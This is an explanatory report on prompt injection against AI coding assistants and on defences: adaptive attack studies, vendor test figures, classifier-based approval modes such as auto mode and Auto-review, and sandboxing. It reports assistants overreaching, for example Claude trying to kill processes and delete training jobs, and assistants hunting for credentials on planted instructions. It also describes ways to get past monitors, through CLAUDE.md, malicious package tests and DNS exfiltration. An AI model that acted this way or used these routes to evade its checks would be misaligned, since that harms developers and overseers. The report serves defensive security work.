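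A good result against a fixed attack was also weak evidence that a model was secure. With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard attack every time, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, typically needing 58 tries for its first success. Adding Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate to 47%, one of the better results in the study.

Training did no better than filtering. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the adaptive search raised that to 96%. Another attack succeeded against StruQ, also a training-based defense, in every case tried. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones, but generating new attacks against the current model throughout training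 helped.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 competitors and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, but did not know whether it had a defence. In the 29 scenarios used in both the automated search and the contest, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. Individual submissions usually failed, but with hundreds of people trying, the few that worked were enough. For example, only 0.2–0.3% of submissions worked when GPT-5 Mini had prompt sandwiching.

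The study favoured attackers in some ways. Its automated search had access to a filter's confidence score, which a stranger who plants text on a web page normally cannot see, and the researchers did not try to measure how much effort a successful attack takes. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the assistant's plan before it reads untrusted text, because these designs would block the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. Vendors have since replaced the models tested. But attackers can rehearse in private against a popular coding assistant, so it is reasonable to assume they are well informed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

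In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers published up to October 2025. Of the 37 on attacks, 14 used automated search to find effective wording, yet researchers were still testing defences mainly against hand-written attack templates.

Wang and colleagues also found that a defence can score well on most benchmarks by discarding every instruction in outside text, because the user's request spells out the whole task. A coding assistant that did this could not follow a project's configuration files or installation guide. Wang and colleagues wrote a benchmark in which the agent needs such material, and none of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

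### Coding editors in 2025

The best-known injection test on coding editors is already out of date. For *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They put each text in a rule file, which tells an assistant about a project's coding conventions, and placed the file in one of five real codebases. Then they gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot an ordinary task and recorded which commands it ran.

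The attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time, with similar rates across programming languages. The assistants also helped the attacker with details. When a planted instruction told one assistant to find cloud credentials, it began scanning the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the full scan was inefficient.

The underlying models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced several times. The test was also severe, because assistants are supposed to follow rule files, and a model that obeys a poisoned one is partly working as intended. But Liu and colleagues did not need to adapt their attacks: in 2025 an attacker could take over a leading coding assistant about half the time with a fixed set of texts written in advance.

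### The developers' own figures

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic gives the most detailed breakdown, by type of task and number of attempts, and uses attacks from Gray Swan, an outside security firm, in several of its tests.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack from Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. That was a good result for late 2025, when some rival models failed up to 92% of the time.

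By July 2026, attack success rates were much lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same rate as for GPT-5.5. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors, though the benchmark was not its own. The tests predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in September 2026.

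A test that stopped at 15 attempts would have missed most of GPT-5 Mini's weaknesses, because Nasr and colleagues' search typically took 58 tries to find its first success against the model.

Attack success rates also vary widely with the model's task. VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.6 system card reported that all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment failed, even without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

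The later Opus 4.8 did not repeat the zero for coding. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards switched on. A newer model would not normally be so much worse, so the attacks had probably become stronger, which is a reason to be wary of any zero. The safeguards still cut the success rate by about 70%, so a developer would want them.

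The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards across 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. Without safeguards, according to Anthropic, 3.70% of attacks succeeded, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model, and the safeguards stopped the remaining attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 without safeguards, at 0.93%, but worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, so the safest model on one test may not be the safest on another.

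### Six thousand emails

One of the more encouraging results of 2026 came from a hobby project that invited the public to extract secrets from an AI personal assistant by email. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded (Willison, 2026). Fernando Irarrázaval built the assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source program, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, and gave it a file of secrets. Its instructions told it never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email.

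Willison took this as a sign that the labs' training was working. He still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out success by a cleverer attacker.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 6,000 attempts, that is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. This bound is impressive if the next attacker resembles the people who took part, but it is little help in predicting how often a professional with a new technique would succeed.

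Irarrázaval's assistant also had an easier job than a coding assistant, because he could forbid it to act on anything in an email. A coding assistant has to follow some of the instructions it reads.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

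1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a minor nuisance to an attacker who can send emails automatically, but a much bigger problem for one who has to wait for a developer to open a particular web page.

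Real attempts are not independent, so a formula that assumes they are can overestimate or underestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give about 38% after ten independent attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that the 4.7% is an average over easy and hard scenarios. When scenarios differ in difficulty, the formula overestimates how many of them attacks will eventually succeed in. In an extreme case, attacks might always work in five scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 95. The success rate would then be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100 attempts, while the formula would predict 99.4%.

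When attackers learn from failed attempts, the formula instead underestimates their chance of success. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the early attempts failed. The attacking model then found a few that partly worked, refined them, and soon had one that worked reliably. An estimate based on the early success rate would have been far too low.

An attack can also reach many developers at once. If 10,000 assistants read the same poisoned page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about ten victims. But many of those assistants run the same model on the same text, so they tend to fail together, and the actual number could be zero or far more than ten.

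### Is 99% good enough?

In September 2025 *The Economist* argued that people who build on language models should accept that the models are unreliable and design with tolerances and redundancy, as other engineers do with unreliable materials. Willison replied that 99% is a failing grade in security.

*The Economist*'s advice works well for accidents. A bridge builder who is unsure of the steel can use more of it, because the wind isn't aimed at the weakest beam. Similarly, a coding assistant that misreads a request and tries to delete a database isn't trying to get around the checks, so each added check makes such accidents rarer.

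Willison's reply applies when an attacker can keep trying. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were unrelated, but an attacker can look for text that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues report that combining filters did not stop their attacks. Layers of defense are more useful together when they fail for different reasons. Text that gets past a filter does not open a blocked network connection, so a design that combines a filter with a network block follows *The Economist*'s advice and meets Willison's objection.

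The value of a 99% block rate also depends on which attacks were tested. Stopping 99% of a published list may provide almost no protection against a determined attacker, while holding an adaptive attacker to a 1% success rate is a real achievement. In late 2025, Anthropic reached about 1% with its browser extension against an attacker who combined several known techniques, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the remaining risk as meaningful.

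Many attackers post the same malicious text in a thousand places and settle for whichever attacks succeed. A filter that stops 99% of these attacks protects most of the people who would have been victims. Someone building a hobby website mainly has to worry about attackers like these. But a professional attacker could justify spending a month on the maintainer of a package that millions of programs depend on, so that maintainer has less reason to be reassured by the 99% figure.

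## Can an automatic check on each action replace human approval?

The filters tested so far mostly read text entering the model. A check can also happen after the model requests a tool call and before the harness carries it out. At first developers did this check themselves. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each began offering a second model that does it instead, and Anthropic has since made its version the default.

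### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the developer for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. People who get many such prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

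Those figures alone don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands an assistant proposes are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice means any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

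OpenAI found the same habits among Codex users inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority had approved every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This may be partly because a plan is easier to understand than a line of shell code. But users also reject plans because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

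### How auto mode works

In auto mode, a classifier handles most approvals instead of the developer. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode, and this is no longer limited to particular plans.

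Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the March post describe what happens to each tool call:

1. The harness compares the call with any permission rules the developer or their employer has written. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets it through. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. The harness approves most file reading, and edits inside the project folder, without consulting the classifier. It makes exceptions for a few protected locations, such as Claude Code's own configuration.
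3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the developer.
5. If the call runs, a separate probe scans the result for planted instructions before Claude reads it. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place.

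The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. The second stage runs only if the first answer is to block, and in it the model reasons about the same action before deciding.

The classifier's default rules cover actions such as sending sensitive data outside, deploying to live systems, and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. A clear request from the user overrides most of these rules. In Anthropic's example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to force-push this branch does. The classifier also applies restrictions stated in the conversation, so if the developer writes "don't push", it should block pushes until the developer says otherwise. But it relies on rereading that message each time, so the restriction can be lost if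 the harness drops the message when condensing a long conversation to save space.

The classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outsider, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule is one of the "hard denials", which are still a filter because Anthropic writes them in ordinary prose and the classifier has to recognise when an action falls under one. A deny rule in the permission settings is firmer, because the harness applies it before the classifier runs.

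### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of Claude's tool calls, and the project's CLAUDE.md file, where developers write standing instructions for the assistant. The harness removes Claude's own prose and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes Claude's prose from the classifier's input so that it cannot mislead the classifier, for example with a claim that the user has already approved something. Removing tool results keeps hostile web pages and files out too. Suppose Claude reads a file with a planted instruction to send the project's passwords to some address, and tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the attempt because the user didn't ask for it.

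Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It missed more actions that went beyond what the user wanted when the inputs included Claude's prose and the tool results. It missed the fewest when given only tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The missing information makes some actions hard to check. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name Claude looked up from one it invented. A command may also delete a folder that an earlier command found, without naming the folder. Recent versions of Claude Code block such deletions until Claude writes out the exact path.

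Strangers' text generally doesn't reach the classifier, but CLAUDE.md is an exception. The file travels with the project, so in a downloaded project a stranger may have written it. Anthropic made the classifier ignore auto mode settings stored in the project folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own permissions. But the classifier does read CLAUDE.md, so an instruction there can influence both Claude and the classifier.

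### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, works alongside a sandbox. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without review. When Codex needs to go beyond those limits, for example to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere on the computer, a separate agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the developer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer without widening the sandbox.

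Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

The two companies also made opposite choices about what information to give the check. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool outputs as well as the user's messages, and can look up more information, though it rarely does. This makes it more likely to identify where "job abc123" came from, but planted text can also reach it and may lead it to let a harmful command run outside the sandbox. The reviewer doesn't check commands that stay inside the sandbox, so the developer depends on the sandbox's limits to contain any harmful ones.

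In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests from real internal use that people had approved. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an assistant overreached. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run a stranger's code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and tampering. OpenAI says most of the extra misses weren't serious. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", because both people and automated attackers found ways to mislead it.

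### The misses Anthropic measured in March

Anthropic tested the first public version of its classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls that Claude Code made for Anthropic's employees. The second was 52 real cases of Claude overreaching, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to steal data, many of them disguised.

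| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage made auto mode usable by cutting false alarms to a twentieth of their previous level, but it also nearly tripled the number of real cases missed. Anthropic could have shipped a stricter classifier, but it would have blocked one harmless call in twelve, and similar interruptions had led people to turn off the approval prompts.

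The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, of which about nine were missed. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic still calls the 17% "the honest number" because the cases were actions Claude had actually attempted.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version did more harm than good. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

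The first independent test, reported by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a miss rate well above 17% on tasks with clear goals but deliberately vague limits. One reason was that Claude could do damage by editing files in the project folder, and auto mode does not send those edits to the classifier. Anthropic defends this exemption by arguing that developers can review such edits through version control, which keeps a history of changes.

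### A test on 1,053 people

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

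The testers refused 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
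| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Having a person review the commands the classifier let through would have raised the total caught to only 943, or 89.6%. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

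Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. Even early in a session, they refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The artificial setting probably made people look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer who sees a command aimed at the company's customer database may be more alert. But people who know they are being evaluated might also take more care than usual. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions. Even with these doubts, the gap of 75 percentage points is large enough to make Anthropic's conclusion that the classifier beats somebody clicking through prompts convincing.

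### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of seven out of ten meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm at that level or above appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

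This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged ten of every 1,000 manual sessions but thirty of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall (about 0.7 sessions per 1,000, against 0.6), despite the lower percentage among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the result is consistent with auto mode being safer but doesn't establish it.

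Auto mode has prevented some severe harm. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. No attacker was involved, and the classifier stopped the commands before they ran.

### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier for Anthropic. It inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

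Apollo then retested the classifier on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the second, held-out set is more informative, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks it was shown. It suggests that the classifier had learned something more general. But a held-out set is still fixed, and an adaptive attacker would study the strengthened classifier and write new attacks against it. Anthropic points out that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't describe everyday use. For the same reason, it is more relevant to the risk of an attacker who has already taken control of the assistant.

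### What zero successes in 720 attempts can establish

Trajectory Labs tested whole attacks, from planted text to harmful result. The firm ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times against each model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If all 720 runs against a model were independent, the rule of thumb applied earlier to the 6,000 emails would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario used the same text and the same model, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound rises to about 4%. The right bound for attacks like these is somewhere between the two.

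Even the wider bound applies only to attacks like those tested. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the reported results. The attacks were therefore new to the models tested, but nobody had revised them to defeat those models or the classifier. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results.

The test is also weaker evidence for auto mode than the headline suggests. With all permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if this figure covers the same three models. That left almost nothing for the classifier and the scan to stop, so most of the protection came from the models' training.

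OpenAI's reviewer had many more attacks left to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. Auto-review removed about two-thirds of the successes, well short of the 99.3% that OpenAI measured on its own synthetic injections. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some attacks may have succeeded without making any request that Auto-review examines. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

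### Commands that do more than they say

The text of a command may give an automatic check very little information about what the command will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The assistant proposes a standard command, `make clean && make`, which follows steps listed in a file called a Makefile. Depending on the project's Makefile, the same command can delete only the build files or delete the source code and its history as well.

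Anthropic's classifier can evaluate a script that Claude wrote earlier in the session, because the script's text was part of a tool call. If the script was already in the project, the classifier doesn't receive its text even if Claude read it, because the harness removes the result of that read from the transcript. This removal protects the classifier from hostile text, but it also withholds the text it needs to judge the script.

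Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on two benchmarks. The first has 682 tasks in which an ordinary request can lead to harm through planted instructions, the assistant's mistakes, or a dangerous situation in the project. Harm occurred in 19.7% of these tasks with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks the assistant to run secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these tasks with no approval step and 62.7% with auto mode. Auto mode also reduced the share of tasks that the assistant completed safely, from 57.4% to 44.0% on the first benchmark and from 17.6% to 7.8% on the second.

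These numbers don't show how Claude Code performs with Anthropic's own models. Wu and colleagues used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the assistant and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier. The runs without approval also used different software around the assistant, which could account for some of the difference. And the researchers were promoting a rival design. Still, a better classifier would have the same problem on the second benchmark, since it would receive the same uninformative command.

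Wu and colleagues' own design, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project. A model then gets a short report of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command read a password file or tried to use the network. If the model rejects the command, the harness restores the earlier state. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, using the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first benchmark and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

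The approver also needed the effects report to tell safe commands from dangerous ones. Each task on the second benchmark had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without the report, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the twins and allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. With it, those rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%.

Caper is still a filter, because a model has to decide whether the effects fit the user's request. An attacker who knew about it could write code that is harmless during the trial run and does its damage later, and neither benchmark includes such attackers. Caper also depends on an access limit, since the trial run must have no outside network connection. The harness can restore a deleted file but can't recall a password that has already been sent.

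### The dispute of August 2026

At a conference in July, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and that nearly everyone at the company used auto mode. Anthropic is more cautious in its documentation, where it warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". In the August announcement, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

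Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier was better than asking people to approve everything, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study. He described an attack that might still work, in which a malicious package's test instructions include downloading a second package that steals data. He wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this. The user has asked for the tests, and installing packages is a normal part of running them.

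In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports that later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger got untrusted code past auto mode. By Rehberger's own count, this worked in about 80% of his trials. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude's command. Willison at first treated the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because Claude never followed an instruction from the hostile site. A model can be very good at ignoring planted instructions and still run a stranger's harmful code, so Rehberger's result is compatible with Trajectory Labs' result of zero.

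Rehberger advises running unattended assistants in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping passwords and cloud credentials out of their reach, and Willison endorses this advice. Anthropic's documentation similarly distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether Claude asks before acting, from isolation, which determines what an action can reach once it runs. But Anthropic requires isolation only for people who run Claude Code unattended with the checks switched off. For auto mode it treats a sandbox as an optional extra layer, while Rehberger and Willison think one is necessary wherever an attacker might take an interest.

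Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with what developers actually do. It aimed to match "an average user clicking through prompts", and on the available evidence auto mode did much better. In the study of 1,053 testers, people let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%. Auto mode also encourages people to leave assistants running for longer, which gives an assistant more chances to do damage. But the assistant would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions to do as much total harm as it would with those reviewers. The case for auto mode is even stronger for the quarter of sessions that used to start with no checks at all.

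Comparing the classifier with tired reviewers is less useful to a developer who could remove the assistant's credentials instead. The comparison also averages over many dangerous commands, whereas an attacker can pick the kind that the classifier misses and use it on everyone who runs the same version. Willison responded to the August announcement by looking harder for a productive way to run assistants without the data and tools that an attacker could misuse.

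## How is a coding assistant's access removed, and what does that prevent?

A developer who doesn't trust the model or its classifier can restrict what the assistant's commands can access. This applies the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. A program that has only the access its task needs can't do more harm than that access allows, whatever goes wrong.

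Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an assistant into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and filters make failures less likely, while access limits reduce the damage. Anthropic reports that the likelihood of failure has fallen steadily, but that the potential damage grows as people give assistants more access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have rejected a year earlier.

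An access limit still works when the model is deceived, because the operating system enforces it. To open a file, a program must send a request to the operating system, which checks it against the program's permissions. A planted instruction can change which files the model requests, but the instruction isn't part of that check.

In an internal Anthropic security exercise in February 2026, the model gave almost no protection. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions, but it included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training a model to favour its user over a web page would not have helped, because the instructions came from the user.

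Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft, since a classifier would have found nothing unusual. This is slightly overstated, because the auto mode classifier Anthropic released the next month is meant to block sending secrets to outsiders even when the user asks. A sandbox that hides the credentials file still has an advantage, because it doesn't depend on detecting each attempted theft.

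### Files

The harness can inspect a command before running it, but it can't control which programs the command then starts. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits because attackers often use a permitted tool to call a forbidden one. Antigravity failed in a similar way when its file reader blocked access to the .env file but a terminal command printed it. Claude Code's optional sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or a Linux tool called bubblewrap. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox's restrictions apply to every script and program that a command starts.

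Restricting writes stops an attacker from gaining a foothold outside the project. On many computers, a file called .zshrc runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, so a line the attacker adds there would later run outside the sandbox. An attacker could also change git's settings to redirect data, or leave a fake copy of Python where the developer will run it by mistake. By default, the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex block writes to files like these.

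Restricting reads stops commands from obtaining credentials. NVIDIA lists write limits as mandatory but read limits only as recommended, and Claude Code's sandbox also restricts reads less than writes. This is partly reasonable, because a thief can't use a password that never leaves the machine. But with loose read limits, a single mistake in the network rules can expose every password the assistant can read.

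Codex can restrict both with permission profiles, a beta feature. An example profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets commands edit the project but blocks all access to files in it whose names end in .env. Outside the project, commands can read only the system files that common tools need. Under this profile, the terminal command that bypassed Antigravity's file restriction would fail.

### Network connections

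Egress control usually relies on a proxy, a program that passes on other programs' network traffic. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can only connect to a proxy outside it, which checks the requested domain and asks the developer whether to allow new ones. This stops a command from sending data to an unapproved address or downloading malware from one. It also stops a remote shell, in which a program on the developer's machine connects to an attacker's server and runs commands sent from it.

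According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access unless the developer also turns on a separate proxy feature. With the proxy on, commands can reach only the domains the developer has listed. By default, the proxy also blocks addresses on the developer's own machine or private network, so a planted command can't reach internal company servers.

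GitHub puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall by default, partly in case malicious instructions lead it to leak code. OpenAI lets its employees' copies of Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Data can also leak when a computer looks up a site's numerical address. An attacker who controls a domain can plant an instruction telling the assistant to add a secret to the front of the domain name and look up the result. The attacker then reads the secret when the lookup request arrives. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers.

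File limits and network limits depend on each other. An assistant with an open network connection can send out any key it can read. An assistant that can write anywhere may be able to change a settings file used by a program outside the sandbox and use that program's network connection.

### Credentials

Some tasks, such as uploading finished code or signing in to a test server, need credentials. The service that issues a credential can reduce the risk by restricting what it permits and making it expire after an hour. The service's own computers enforce those restrictions even if an attacker has escaped the sandbox. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web domains, for example, Railway's servers would have refused the deletion.

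OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also distinguishes having a valid credential from having authority for a particular action. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, gives each session its own token with reduced permissions, and that token can be revoked without affecting the user's. NVIDIA suggests running a coding assistant on a developer's own machine under a separate user account where possible. The operating system can then keep the assistant out of the developer's private files.

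The other remedy is to let the assistant use a credential without ever having it. The cloud version of Claude Code does this when it exchanges code with GitHub:

1. Git, running inside the sandbox, sends its request to a proxy outside, using a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request. For example, it makes sure that an upload goes only to the branch (a separate line of work in the project) set for this session.
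3. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

The real token never enters the sandbox, so nothing a stranger writes can make the model reveal it. The assistant can still misuse its access, because the proxy accepts malicious code sent to the permitted branch.

In Codex's cloud version, setup scripts run first, with internet access and any secrets they need to install packages. Codex then deletes the secrets and starts the model, with the network off by default. A malicious package could steal secrets during setup, but an instruction planted in a bug report could not, because the model reads the report only after the secrets are deleted.

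### Disposable virtual machines

Programs in an ordinary sandbox share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel can let them escape the sandbox. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break through the software that runs it. If the developer deletes the virtual machine after each task, any malware the attacker installed there is deleted with it.

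Anthropic uses three designs for its products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container (an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers) with no access to the user's own files. This leaves an attacker little to steal or damage, but it also gives Claude less to work with.

Claude Code runs on the developer's computer because it needs the developer's files and tools. The developer can restrict it with a sandbox and approve exceptions. The sandbox can also save the developer some work. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits don't need approval.

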